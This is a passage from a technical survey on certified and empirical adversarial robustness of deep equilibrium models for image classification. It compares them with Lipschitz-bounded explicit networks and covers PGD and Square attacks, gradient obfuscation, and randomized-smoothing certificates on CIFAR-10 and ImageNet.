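- An equilibrium layer in which every neuron can feed every other needs about k² weights for k neurons, while an explicit network with L layers needs about k²/L. For the same number of parameters, the explicit network can have √L times as many neurons.

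The comparison covers two designs with similar numbers of parameters on five tasks. The times are per time step for the first three tasks and per image for the last two.

| Task | REN | R2DN | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modeling aircraft vibrations | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22.4 times |
| Estimating the state of a physical system | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30.0 times |
| Feedback control | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 45.7 times |
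| MNIST, read pixel by pixel | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27.3 times |
| CIFAR-10, read pixel by pixel | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 14.5 times |

R2DN was slightly less accurate on aircraft vibrations and CIFAR-10, more accurate at state estimation and about equal on the other two tasks.

The RENs in these experiments had strictly triangular feedback matrices, so the software could compute the neurons exactly, one after another. Such an equilibrium layer is an explicit network with one neuron per layer, and it is slow because a graphics processor cannot compute the neurons in parallel. A REN with full feedback would have needed an iterative solver, and the speedups do not measure how long that solver would take.

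The experiments also tested only the guarantee that the model forgets its initial state. Barbara and colleagues left models with a prescribed Lipschitz bound to future work and reported no certified accuracy, so the R2DN results are evidence about speed and accuracy rather than robustness to attacks.

### Explicit networks in 2026

Explicit networks with Lipschitz limits have improved considerably since the LBEN experiments. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduced a design that scales to two billion parameters. Its main components are orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. A stack of them therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which equals the usual bound obtained by multiplying the layers' constants.

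LipNeXt multiplies each matrix by a small rotation at every training step to keep it orthogonal, which normal training updates would not do. The exact rotation is a matrix exponential, which is slow to compute, but large networks take small steps, so the first few terms of the exponential's series are accurate enough. Once per epoch, the software replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

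LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or -1. Such a filter just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some features by one position and mixes channels with the orthogonal matrices. The shifts have no weights, while the converted LBEN needs filters as large as the image.

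The table compares accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, with certified accuracy at three l2 radii.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBEN from SLL | Not reported | 65.5 | 56.2 | 47.2 | 38.0 |
| Cayley Large | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL Large | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL X-Large | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
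| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, extra training images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

At 36/255, the LBEN is 17 points behind the best LipNeXt trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and 25.5 points behind the one also trained on images from a generative model. It is even behind Cayley Large, a 2021 design with orthogonal convolutions. At 108/255, the LBEN leads Cayley Large by 6 points, but most of this lead comes from the SLL network, which already certified 36.3%.

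Size accounts for part of the gap. The large SLL network certified 9 points more at 36/255 than the small one from which the LBEN started. Havens and colleagues acknowledge that their results fall short of the largest explicit networks, and say they had to start from a small network because of the computation needed to solve a fixed-point equation for each image. LipNeXt shows how much scale can matter. On ImageNet, a standard 1,000-class photograph dataset, its two-billion-parameter version certified 41.2% of images at radius 36/255, and a separately trained model of the same size certified 22.4% at radius 1.

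On CIFAR-100, the LBEN reached 29.1% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255, compared with 44.1% for LipNeXt trained without extra images. Hu and colleagues include no implicit networks in their comparisons. No later DEQ seems to have improved on the l2 certificates that Havens and colleagues reported in 2023.

The gap does not come from functions that an LBEN cannot represent. LipNeXt's nonlinearity replaces some features with their absolute values, and

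-|x| = x - 2 ReLU(x),

which is the one-feature layer above with b = 0. Shifts and orthogonal matrices also fit into an LBEN with a Lipschitz limit of 1. One could therefore convert LipNeXt's main blocks to equilibrium form and continue training them with feedback, as Havens and colleagues did with SLL. Nobody seems to have tried this, and at LipNeXt's size it would require a much cheaper way to store and solve the equilibrium layers.

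## Attacks on generic deep equilibrium models

Most certificates described so far require every input to have exactly one solution, which a generic DEQ does not guarantee. Apart from randomized smoothing, which *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) applies to DEQs, the evidence about the robustness of generic models comes from attacks.

### Why a stable solution can still move

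Yang, Pang and Liu (2022) note in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* that experiments contradict the expectation that DEQs resist attacks. Researchers had expected this resistance because a DEQ's solution is usually a local attractor, so further iterations bring the features back after a slight disturbance.

An attack on a deep equilibrium model changes the input, which is part of the equilibrium equation, so the solution itself moves and convergence doesn't undo the attack. Take the neuron z = ReLU(0.9z + c) with c = 1, whose solution is 10. If something pushes z to 11, each iteration removes a tenth of the remaining excess and z returns to 10. But if an adversary changes the input so that c rises from 1 to 1.1, the solution becomes 11, and the solver converges to 11 as reliably as it did to 10.

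A follow-up paper, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023), splits the growth of the disturbance into two parts. At each iteration, the features inherit the accumulated difference, and the altered input adds to it again, whereas an ordinary residual network receives the image only at its first layer. In the example, the first iteration adds 0.1, each later iteration keeps 90% of the accumulated difference and adds another 0.1, and the total approaches 1.

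A strong attractor still makes the solution less sensitive to c. With 0.5 in place of 0.9, the same change in c moves the solution by only 0.2. But larger input weights can cancel this benefit, just as they can cancel the benefit of a large m in a monDEQ.

### The first attacks

In *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks*, Gurumurthy, Bai and colleagues (2021) attacked small multiscale DEQs within l2 radius 1, mainly to find a faster attack. Their joint method updates the features, the gradient and the image together in each iteration, whereas PGD solves for the features and then for the gradient at every step. The joint method took 1.4 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 4.4 seconds for PGD.

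| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under the joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.5% | 80.1% | 65.9% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.2% | 96.5% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 78.5% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 54.9% | 37.4% | 36.2% |

The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model lost almost all its accuracy under attack. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images that PGD has just perturbed, raised that accuracy to 37% but lowered clean accuracy from 78% to 55%.

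On the MNIST model with standard training, the joint attack's success rate was 14 percentage points higher than PGD's. The joint result varied by almost 5 points, but the gap is an early sign that a standard attack can miss adversarial examples for a DEQ.

### How a DEQ can mislead an attack

PGD attacks on a DEQ normally compute the gradient with the implicit function theorem, whose formula is valid only at a fixed point. If the solver stops elsewhere, the resulting gradient can be badly wrong.

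For example, plain iteration on the neuron z = ReLU(-2z + x) at x = 3 alternates between 3 and 0. If the program stops after three iterations, it returns 3. Near x = 3, this output equals x, so its true slope is 1. The formula, however, depends on whether the neuron is active at the returned value. Since -2 × 3 + 3 is negative, the neuron is inactive there, and the formula gives a slope of 0. An attack that relies on this gradient leaves the input unchanged, even though a small change to the input would change the output.

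This is an example of gradient obfuscation, in which a network seems robust only because attacks receive useless gradients. Yang, Pang and Liu found a severe case on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained a DEQ with the implicit gradient, allowing 8 solver iterations for the features and 7 for the gradient. The solver never came close to a solution, with a residual that stayed above 75% of the size of the layer's output. They then attacked the network in several ways at l-infinity radius 8/255.

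| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.24% |
| PGD, implicit gradient, 10 steps | 79.97% |
| PGD, implicit gradient, 1,000 steps | 80.10% |
| PGD, unrolled gradient, 10 steps | 37.07% |
| PGD, unrolled gradient, 1,000 steps | 36.39% |
| Square | 5.95% |

With the implicit gradient, the attack slightly improved the network's accuracy, and running it for a hundred times as many steps didn't change the result. Attacking with the unrolled gradient, which is computed by backpropagating through a few extra iterations of the layer, showed that more than half of this apparent robustness was false. The Square attack, which uses no gradients, tries random changes and keeps those that make the scores worse. It fooled the network on almost every image.

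Bai and colleagues introduced Jacobian regularization to stabilize ordinary training. Yang, Pang and Liu raised its weight to eight times the usual value, but the solver still failed to converge. They restored convergence by allowing 18 iterations for the features and 20 for the gradient, and accuracy under PGD was then about 40% with either gradient. Training with the unrolled gradient also restored convergence. It needed only the original 8 iterations and processed images about 60% faster than the 18-iteration version.

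### Gradients from inside the solver

Attacking with the implicit gradient can still be difficult when the solver converges. This gradient depends only on the final state, not on the states the solver passed through. Those earlier states have the same shape as the final one, so a defender can classify from any of them. If the defender does so, an attacker who differentiates at the final state is attacking a different function from the one in use.

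Yang, Pang and Liu developed two ways to estimate gradients at intermediate states. They call the first the simultaneous adjoint. The usual gradient calculation solves the linear equation

u = J'u + g,

where J is the Jacobian of the layer with respect to the features and g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the features. Normally, the software starts solving for u only after it has found the final features. The simultaneous adjoint instead updates u after every step of the forward solver, using J and g at the current state. Broyden's method already maintains an estimate of an inverse Jacobian, and the adjoint reuses it. Multiplying u by the layer's derivative with respect to the image then gives a gradient for that state.

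This resembles the joint attack by Gurumurthy and colleagues, but it keeps the image fixed while the solver runs. Changing the image at the same time couples the three calculations and makes it harder for them to converge.

The other method, unrolling, starts from an intermediate state and applies the damped update

z → (1 - λ)z + λf(z, x)

a few times, then backpropagates through just those updates. An attacker can choose the starting state, the number of updates and the step size λ. More updates are not always better. Against predictions from the third state, the most effective choice was a single full update from the first state. Yang, Pang and Liu suggest that the perturbation needs the following iterations to build up.

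Either estimate can replace the usual gradient in PGD or in AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that includes Square. An attacker can also average the estimates over all the states.

### Early exit and averaging

Yang, Pang and Liu also used the intermediate states in two defenses. Early exit stops the solver at the state that had the highest accuracy under ordinary PGD on a separate set of images. Averaging classifies from the mean of all the states. Both need almost no extra memory.

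They tested these defenses on two adversarially trained DEQs at l-infinity radius 8/255. DEQ-Large has 10 million parameters, similar in size to the explicit network ResNet-18, and DEQ-XL has 48 million, similar to WideResNet-34-10. The table shows the lowest accuracy in percent under either PGD or AutoAttack, first with gradients from the final state and then with gradients from intermediate states or their average.

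| Network and state used | Clean | Final-state gradients | Intermediate or averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEQ-Large, final | 78.0 | 37.3 | 49.7 |
| DEQ-Large, early exit | 79.6 | 51.9 | 25.4 |
| DEQ-Large, averaging | 79.7 | 49.0 | 47.1 |
| DEQ-XL, final | 82.9 | 44.0 | 55.8 |
| DEQ-XL, early exit | 80.1 | 51.4 | 48.9 |
| DEQ-XL, averaging | 81.2 | 51.7 | 52.9 |

Early exit seemed the best defense for DEQ-Large until the attack used intermediate gradients, which halved its accuracy to 25.4%. The drop was even larger for a DEQ trained with the implicit gradient and 50 solver iterations, whose accuracy with early exit was 75% under ordinary PGD but only 12% under an adapted attack. The more iterations these networks used in training, the more robust their intermediate states appeared to ordinary PGD, so the apparent gain was largely an artifact.

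Averaging the solver's states, rather than using only the final one, raised the lowest accuracy by about 10 points for DEQ-Large and 8 for DEQ-XL, possibly because the attacker has to mislead many states at once. But the attacks on the averaged output also used approximate gradients. Because the solver runs for only eight iterations, an attacker could store every step and backpropagate through all of them to get the exact gradient. The main results do not include such an attack, so the true robust accuracy could be considerably lower.

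Ordinary PGD was enough to defeat networks without adversarial training, reducing a DEQ-Large from 92.5% clean accuracy to 0%. Stopping the fixed-point solver after its first iteration left 1.3% accuracy under the strongest attack and lowered clean accuracy to 38.8%. The attractor property thus gave essentially no protection at this radius.

### Comparison with explicit networks of the same size

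Yang, Pang and Liu compared their DEQs with published results for explicit networks that were also adversarially trained with PGD. The following table also includes the DEQs without averaging.

| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| DEQ-Large, averaging | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
| DEQ-Large, final state | 78.03% | 42.67% | 37.27% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
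| DEQ-XL, averaging | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |
| DEQ-XL, final state | 82.92% | 48.58% | 43.97% |

Yang, Pang and Liu conclude that DEQs are competitive with explicit networks or slightly more robust. The claim that they are more robust depends on DEQ-XL's AutoAttack result, which is 1.9 points above WideResNet's. AutoAttack is normally the harder test, but with averaging, both DEQs did worse under PGD. Yang, Pang and Liu think this happened because AutoAttack adapts too closely to inaccurate gradients. If we use the lower of each network's two results, DEQ-Large is 1.4 points behind ResNet-18, and DEQ-XL is 0.5 points behind WideResNet.

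Averaging is also a defense that the explicit networks lacked. When the two models used the final state, as DEQs normally do, they were about 11 and 8 points behind the explicit networks. These gaps may partly reflect training methods. Researchers have spent years refining adversarial training for explicit networks, and some of the refinements fail on DEQs. When Yang, Li and colleagues tried a standard amount of weight decay, which penalizes large weights, the loss became undefined after about 20 epochs.

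### Training and correcting the intermediate states

Adversarial training normally applies the loss only to the final state. Yang, Li and colleagues instead applied it to a randomly chosen solver state at each training step, to make all the states robust to attacks.

They also added a correction at inference. A classifier's prediction has high entropy when it spreads its probability over many classes. For about three-quarters of the images, the prediction had higher entropy on the attacked version than on the original. They therefore pause the solver after every second iteration and take ten gradient steps that change the image, within the allowed radius, to make the prediction more confident. Over eight iterations, this adds 40 gradient steps per image.

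For each model, they ran 144 versions of PGD, one for each combination of eight starting states, nine unrolling lengths and two step sizes. They also ran AutoAttack with adapted gradients. Some models were trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the predictions for an image and its perturbed version. All DEQs in the table are the size of ResNet-18 and use early exit, and the radius is again 8/255.

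| Model | Clean | PGD at final state | Strongest adapted PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEQ, PGD training | 77.89% | 50.55% | 49.45% | 47.58% |
| With both additions | 80.63% | 54.91% | 49.22% | 43.79% |
| DEQ, TRADES | 74.92% | 51.92% | 50.46% | 50.33% |
| With both additions | 78.89% | 56.09% | 55.18% | 51.50% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 81.47% | Not reported | Not reported | 49.14% |

The second row shows that the measured effect of the two additions depends on the attack. Under ordinary PGD, they made the PGD-trained DEQ 4 points more robust. The gain disappeared under adapted PGD, and under AutoAttack the model was almost 4 points less robust than without them.

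With TRADES, the combined method was 2.4 points more accurate than ResNet-18 under AutoAttack. Yang, Li and colleagues present this as DEQs outperforming a strong explicit network, but the method's clean accuracy was 2.6 points lower and it needs much more computation per image. Most of the robustness was present without either addition, since the TRADES-trained DEQ alone was 1.2 points ahead of ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, with clean accuracy 6.5 points lower.

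These attacks were much more thorough than those in most DEQ studies, but unrolling treats the starting state as fixed, so the gradients do not account for how the earlier entropy steps would respond to a different image. Yang, Li and colleagues considered special handling of these steps unnecessary, though they did check that attacks designed for their other models were no stronger and that Square was weaker than PGD. An attack that differentiates through the correction might still lower the 51.50%.

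Early exit also performed very differently in the two studies. It fell to 25.4% for DEQ-Large in the original study but stayed at 47.6% for a similarly trained model in the follow-up, even though the 144 attacks included the settings that had worked so well before. The reason is unclear, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for early exit in general.

### Lyapunov-stable models

Chu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models*, returned to the attractor idea and tried to guarantee it using Lyapunov theory. This theory proves stability by finding a quantity V, similar to energy, that falls along every path of a system. If V keeps falling until the system reaches an equilibrium, the system returns there after a small disturbance.

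LyaDEQ treats F(z) = f(z, x) - z as the direction in which the features move. A small neural network learns a Lyapunov function V, and a module checks whether V decreases fast enough along F. If it doesn't, the module makes the smallest change to F that achieves the required decrease. A final layer with orthogonal weights is meant to keep the features of different classes apart.

Lyapunov stability describes how a system behaves when its starting state is disturbed but its equation stays the same. A DEQ solver always starts from zero, and an attack changes the equation by changing the input, so the theorem does not cover adversarial images.

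The formulas also pose a problem, because the learned V is zero only at z = 0. If V fell along every path, every image would lead to the same features, z = 0. In practice, the module acts on the solution that the DEQ has already found. At that solution, F is zero, so the module's output depends only on z and V. The module thus works like one more layer on top of the DEQ and does not change how the solution responds to the image.

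On CIFAR-10, LyaDEQ had 43.96% accuracy under PGD at l-infinity radius 8/255, compared with 11.12% for a plain DEQ, and both had clean accuracy of almost 88%. But Chu and colleagues used only ordinary PGD and a similar attack without a random start, with between 2 and 10 steps. They did not use intermediate gradients, the Square attack or AutoAttack.

Several results suggest that these attacks failed to find many adversarial examples:

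- LyaDEQ's accuracy fell by about 43 points at radius 2/255 but by only one more point when the radius was four times as large. A good attack should gain much more from the extra room. Chu and colleagues interpret the flat curve as insensitivity to the radius.
- For the version trained with TRADES, accuracy at 8/255 was 72.42% under the attack without a random start and 48.33% under PGD. Random noise at the start should not make a 24-point difference if the gradients are reliable.
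- Three conventional convolutional networks kept 35% to 37% accuracy at 8/255, while ten-step PGD had reduced the ordinarily trained DEQ-Large to zero.

The reported gain is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Running Square on the trained LyaDEQ would be a simple first check, because Square does not use gradients.

A related family of networks offers better support for the attractor idea. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?* (Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues, 2024) studied convolutional networks whose layers send signals both forward and backward until the network settles into a steady state of an energy function. On CIFAR-10, these networks averaged 58% accuracy over a range of attacks and strengths without adversarial training, compared with 43% for a standard convolutional network and 60% to 61% for adversarially trained ones.

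Mansingh and colleagues also checked for gradient obfuscation. AutoAttack gave similar results to PGD, and PGD became stronger as the network approached its steady state, whereas one would expect it to weaken if convergence were hiding the gradient. These networks are not DEQs, and they also differ from DEQs in their connections and training rule, so the gain in robustness may have little to do with having an equilibrium. The team notes that DEQs alone are not robust.

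### Monotone and generic models under the same attack

No published study seems to have compared monotone and generic DEQs of the same size, trained in the same way, under a strong attack. The closest is the MNIST experiment by Revay's team, which used a one-step l2 attack on models of the same form. In that experiment, the generic DEQ made fewer errors than the monDEQ.

Chu and colleagues also attacked IBP-MonDEQ, Wei and Kolter's monotone model with interval bounds, on the same datasets as a plain DEQ. The table lists percent accuracy on clean images, then under PGD at l-infinity radii 2/255 and 8/255.

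| Dataset | Plain DEQ | IBP-MonDEQ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.0 / 46.0 / 45.2 | 99.3 / 94.9 / 94.6 |
| SVHN | 95.4 / 67.1 / 51.2 | 91.1 / 57.8 / 52.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.7 / 33.4 / 11.1 | 80.3 / 27.6 / 23.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.2 / 11.9 / 3.1 | 44.8 / 8.9 / 7.0 |

On the three photograph datasets, the plain DEQ did better at the small radius and IBP-MonDEQ at the large one. IBP-MonDEQ did much better on MNIST, but the plain DEQ's result there is strange. It lost half its accuracy at radius 0.008, whereas PGD barely reduced the accuracy of the small, ordinarily trained MNIST monDEQs at 0.01.

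Chu and colleagues do not show that the two models had the same size or training. The plain DEQ for photographs also receives its input from a 20-layer ResNet, so an attack can exploit weaknesses in those explicit layers. These results therefore do not isolate the effect of monotonicity.

A fair comparison of monotone and generic DEQs also needs equally accurate gradients for both. A monDEQ has a solver that provably converges, so its implicit gradient is accurate if the solver runs long enough. A generic DEQ's solver may stop far from a solution, which can make the gradient misleading. The monDEQ could then look less robust under the same standard attack only because its gradients are more accurate.

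### Exact gradients from reversible models

Reversible DEQs, which McCallum and colleagues introduced in 2025, would remove much of this difficulty. They carry two copies of the features, y and z, and update them in turn:

y_new = (1 - β)y + βf(z, x)

z_new = (1 - β)z + βf(y_new, x).

Given y_new and z_new, the second equation gives the old z, and the first then gives the old y. Backpropagation can therefore reconstruct every solver step without storing them. Apart from rounding errors, this gives the exact gradient of the computation that ran, even if the solver stopped before reaching a solution. Reversing a step requires dividing by 1 - β, which magnifies rounding errors, so the software does the additions and subtractions in 64-bit precision.

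A reversible DEQ with 10 million parameters reached 94.4% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 93.8% for a multiscale DEQ of the same size and 92.9% for ResNet-18. McCallum and colleagues prove that the solver converges when the layer is a contraction, but they do not force the layer to be one, so the model remains generic.

No published work seems to test the robustness of a reversible DEQ. PGD could use the model's gradients directly, without estimating them from intermediate states. If Square still did much better than PGD, the cause would have to be something other than inaccurate gradients. Adversarial training could use the same gradients, which might make it more stable than it has been with the implicit formula.

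## Randomized smoothing for generic models

Randomized smoothing, unlike attacks, gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. The bound applies to a new classifier that takes a vote over the DEQ's labels for many noisy copies of an image, rather than to the DEQ itself. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible l2 guarantee for such votes in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Gao, Hou and colleagues were the first to apply the method to DEQs, in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing*.

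### From votes to a radius

Smoothing starts from any base classifier f. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and returns the label that f is most likely to give the noisy image. Suppose f gives label A with probability p, and p is above 1/2. The smoothed classifier then returns A for every image within l2 radius

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96, because a normal variable falls below 1.96 standard deviations with probability 97.5%.

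The formula comes from finding the classifier that loses its majority soonest when the adversary moves the image in a given direction. Cohen and colleagues proved that this classifier is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to the movement. The noise along that direction is normal with standard deviation σ, so if a share p of the noisy copies falls on the A side, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. Moving the image that far puts it on the boundary, where half the copies fall on each side. Since f could be this linear classifier, no larger radius can be proved from p alone.

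The true p is unknown, so the software uses a lower confidence bound in its place. It guesses A from a first batch of about 100 copies, then computes the bound from how often A occurs in a much larger second batch. If the bound is not above 1/2, the software abstains.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and f labels 9,000 of 10,000 copies "cat". With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.890. Since Φ⁻¹(0.890) is 1.23, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.23 = 0.61. Even if all 10,000 copies agreed, the lower bound on p would be 0.9993 and the radius 3.2σ, or 1.6. Using 100,000 copies would raise the maximum radius only to 3.8σ.

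The 99.9% confidence applies to each image separately, so in a test set of 10,000 images, up to about ten certificates could be wrong on average. The certificate also covers only the vote, so the base classifier may still be easy to fool when it classifies a single image without voting. In use, predictions also come from a vote, usually over fewer noisy copies. An adversary who stays within the radius cannot change the true majority but can bring it close to a tie, which makes the software abstain more often.

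### Why the equation need not have one solution

The randomized smoothing theorem holds for "any deterministic or random function" f. For a DEQ, f can be the whole program, including the solver, its starting point and its iteration limit. The program still returns a label, which counts as a vote, even if the equation has several solutions or none, or the solver stops early. The certificate therefore covers the computation as it is run, whereas certificates for monDEQs usually cover the exact solution.

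A poor solver makes the base classifier's votes less accurate, but the certificates remain valid. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, Gao and colleagues found that a large multiscale DEQ had 67% clean accuracy after smoothing when its solver took 30 steps, 50% with 5 steps and 28% with one.

### The cost of 10,000 equilibria

Each noisy copy has its own fixed-point equation. With 10,000 copies and 30 solver steps, certifying one image takes 300,000 evaluations of the DEQ's layer. This took 12.89 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on an A100 graphics card, or about 36 hours for the full test set. Certifying an ImageNet image took 88.33 seconds with 14 steps of Broyden's method.

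By comparison, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image, but they used ten times as many noisy copies of each image and an older GPU. Their explicit networks were therefore at least eight times as fast per copy.

### Starting from the previous solution

The noisy copies all come from the same image, and training with added noise teaches the network to give them similar features. Gao and colleagues therefore start the solver for each copy from the previous copy's solution instead of from zero. In practice, they process the copies in batches. They run the full number of solver steps on the first batch, then start each later batch from the previous batch's solutions and run only one or three steps.

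This serialized method violates the confidence bound's assumption that the votes are independent. In the extreme case of a solver that returns its starting point unchanged, the other 9,999 votes would repeat the first and add no information.

When the equation has several solutions or none, starting the iteration from one copy's result can also change the result for the next. With plain iteration on the neuron z = ReLU(2z + c), four steps from zero give 1.5 for a copy with c = 0.1. If the next copy has c = -1 and starts from 1.5, its iterates keep growing, although from zero they would stay at 0.

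Starting every copy from the clean image's solution would make the votes independent, but the certificate would still need a correction. The theorem requires the same f for the original and attacked images, and here f would change because its starting point depends on the image. This version was also less accurate in the experiments, with 56% clean accuracy at one step per copy, compared with 63% for the serialized method.

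### Restoring a valid certificate

To correct for the dependence, the software selects some of the copies at random and solves them again from zero with the full number of steps. It counts how many of those that the serialized solver labeled A now get a different label. From this it calculates an upper confidence bound on the share of all A votes that would change, and subtracts that share from the count of A votes. The certified radius then follows from the usual formula. Each of the two confidence bounds fails with probability at most 0.05%, so the total failure probability is still at most 0.1%.

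This works because the full solves from zero are independent. The number of copies that both methods label A cannot exceed the number that the full solver labels A, so the corrected count is a conservative substitute for the full solver's count.

In the earlier example, suppose the 9,000 "cat" votes came from the serialized solver. The software checks 1,000 copies, 900 of them labeled "cat", and 9 of those 900 change label. The upper bound on the share of "cat" votes that would change is about 2.6%, which leaves about 8,760 votes. The lower bound on p falls to 0.865, and the radius falls from 0.61 for 9,000 independent votes to 0.55.

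The certificate applies to the smoothed version of the full DEQ, not to the faster approximation. A deployed system therefore has to vote with full solves or apply the same correction to its serialized votes. The check also limits the speedup, so if it covers a tenth of the copies, the whole procedure can be at most ten times as fast as ordinary smoothing with the same solver.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

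Gao and colleagues trained multiscale DEQs with Jacobian regularization on noisy images. The table shows certified accuracy (%) by l2 radius on CIFAR-10 for σ = 0.5. They trained and tested the ResNet-110, an explicit network, in the same way.

| Network and solver | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEQ, 30 steps | 67 | 55 | 45 | 33 | 23 | 12.89 |
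| DEQ, 5 steps | 50 | 41 | 32 | 21 | 15 | 2.59 |
| DEQ, serialized, 3 steps | 66 | 54 | 45 | 33 | 23 | 2.55 |
| DEQ, serialized, 1 step | 63 | 53 | 45 | 32 | 22 | 1.79 |
| ResNet-110 | 65 | 54 | 41 | 32 | 23 | Not reported |

With three steps, the serialized method was five times as fast as ordinary smoothing and lost at most one percentage point. With one step, it was seven times as fast and lost up to four points. Stopping the ordinary solver after five steps took as long as the three-step serialized method but lost 8 to 17 points.

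The next table gives the ImageNet results for σ = 1.0, with those of Cohen and colleagues for ResNet-50 in the last row.

| Network and solver | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEQ, 14 steps | 45 | 39 | 33 | 28 | 22 | 88.33 |
| DEQ, serialized, 3 steps | 44 | 39 | 33 | 28 | 22 | 27.48 |
| DEQ, serialized, 1 step | 40 | 34 | 32 | 27 | 21 | 15.21 |
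| ResNet-50 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 110, with 100,000 copies |

These appear to be the first certificates for any DEQ on ImageNet. Gao and colleagues say that deterministic methods cannot certify DEQs on such large datasets. Explicit networks do not have this limitation, since LipNeXt has deterministic certificates on ImageNet.

The serialized results at the largest radii do not follow from the published formulas. With 10,000 copies and 1,000 checks, the correction limits the radius to about 2.3σ, even if every vote agrees and no label changes. For σ = 0.5 the limit is 1.15, but the reported certified accuracy of the three-step method is 16% at radius 1.25 and 11% at 1.5. On ImageNet the limit is 2.3, but the reported accuracy is 17% at 2.5 and 11% at 3.0. Checking all 10,000 copies would raise the limit only to about 2.9σ. The radii in the two tables are below the limit, but the serialized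 results closest to it may also be somewhat too high. The problem does not affect ordinary smoothing.

No attack made the three-step CIFAR-10 model misclassify a certified image within that image's certified radius. At radius 1.0, the model classified 53% of images correctly under the strongest attack, while 23% were certified. Accuracy was still falling as the attack used more noise samples to estimate each gradient, so a stronger attack might narrow this gap.

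### Comparison with deterministic certificates

On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues report that the three-step method reaches 62% certified accuracy at l2 radius 36/255 and 25% at radius 1, compared with 36% and 4% for an LBEN trained from random weights. An LBEN that Havens and colleagues initialized from an explicit network reached 56.2% and 12.3%. Smoothing has higher certified accuracy than both LBENs, but its certificates are probabilistic and its base network is much less restricted.

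The size of the lead is uncertain by a few percentage points. The same comparison lists a certified accuracy of 56% at radius 72/255 (about 0.28), while the main results give 54% at the smaller radius of 0.25. Certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so the two sets of figures must come from different runs or images.

### How much the equilibrium contributes

Smoothed DEQs and smoothed explicit networks perform similarly at every noise level tested. The table compares the large DEQ, using ordinary smoothing and 30 solver steps, with the ResNet-110 of Cohen and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the DEQ's certified accuracy in percent, then the ResNet's.

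| σ | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 86 / 83 | 68 / 60 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 0.25 | 79 / 77 | 63 / 61 | 47 / 42 | 0 / 0 |
| 0.5 | 67 / 66 | 55 / 55 | 45 / 43 | 23 / 22 |
| 1.0 | 48 / 47 | 41 / 41 | 35 / 34 | 23 / 22 |

More noise allows larger radii but lowers clean accuracy. The zeros occur because the radius cannot exceed 3.2σ for the DEQ and 3.8σ for the ResNet. The DEQ is slightly ahead in most cells, but the two networks come from different studies with different training, so this is weak evidence that DEQs are better suited to smoothing.

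Stabilizing the equilibrium with Jacobian regularization made little difference. A smaller DEQ certified 38% of images at radius 0.5 with or without it. At radius 1.0, the model certified 22% with regularization and 19% without. Adversarial training designed for smoothed classifiers helped much more, raising these figures to 43% at radius 0.5 and 30% at radius 1.0.

Large generic DEQs can have useful l2 certificates, but the protection comes from the noise and the vote. The radius formula uses no property of the fixed-point equation, and an explicit network gives almost the same results. The equilibrium mainly affects speed. Solving for it makes each vote slow to compute, but the serialized method saves time by reusing earlier solutions.

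### Why the l-infinity guarantees are weak

Converting a smoothing certificate from l2 to l-infinity divides its radius by √d, where d is the number of input values. An l2 radius of 1 becomes 4.6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.66/255 on 224 × 224 color images from ImageNet.

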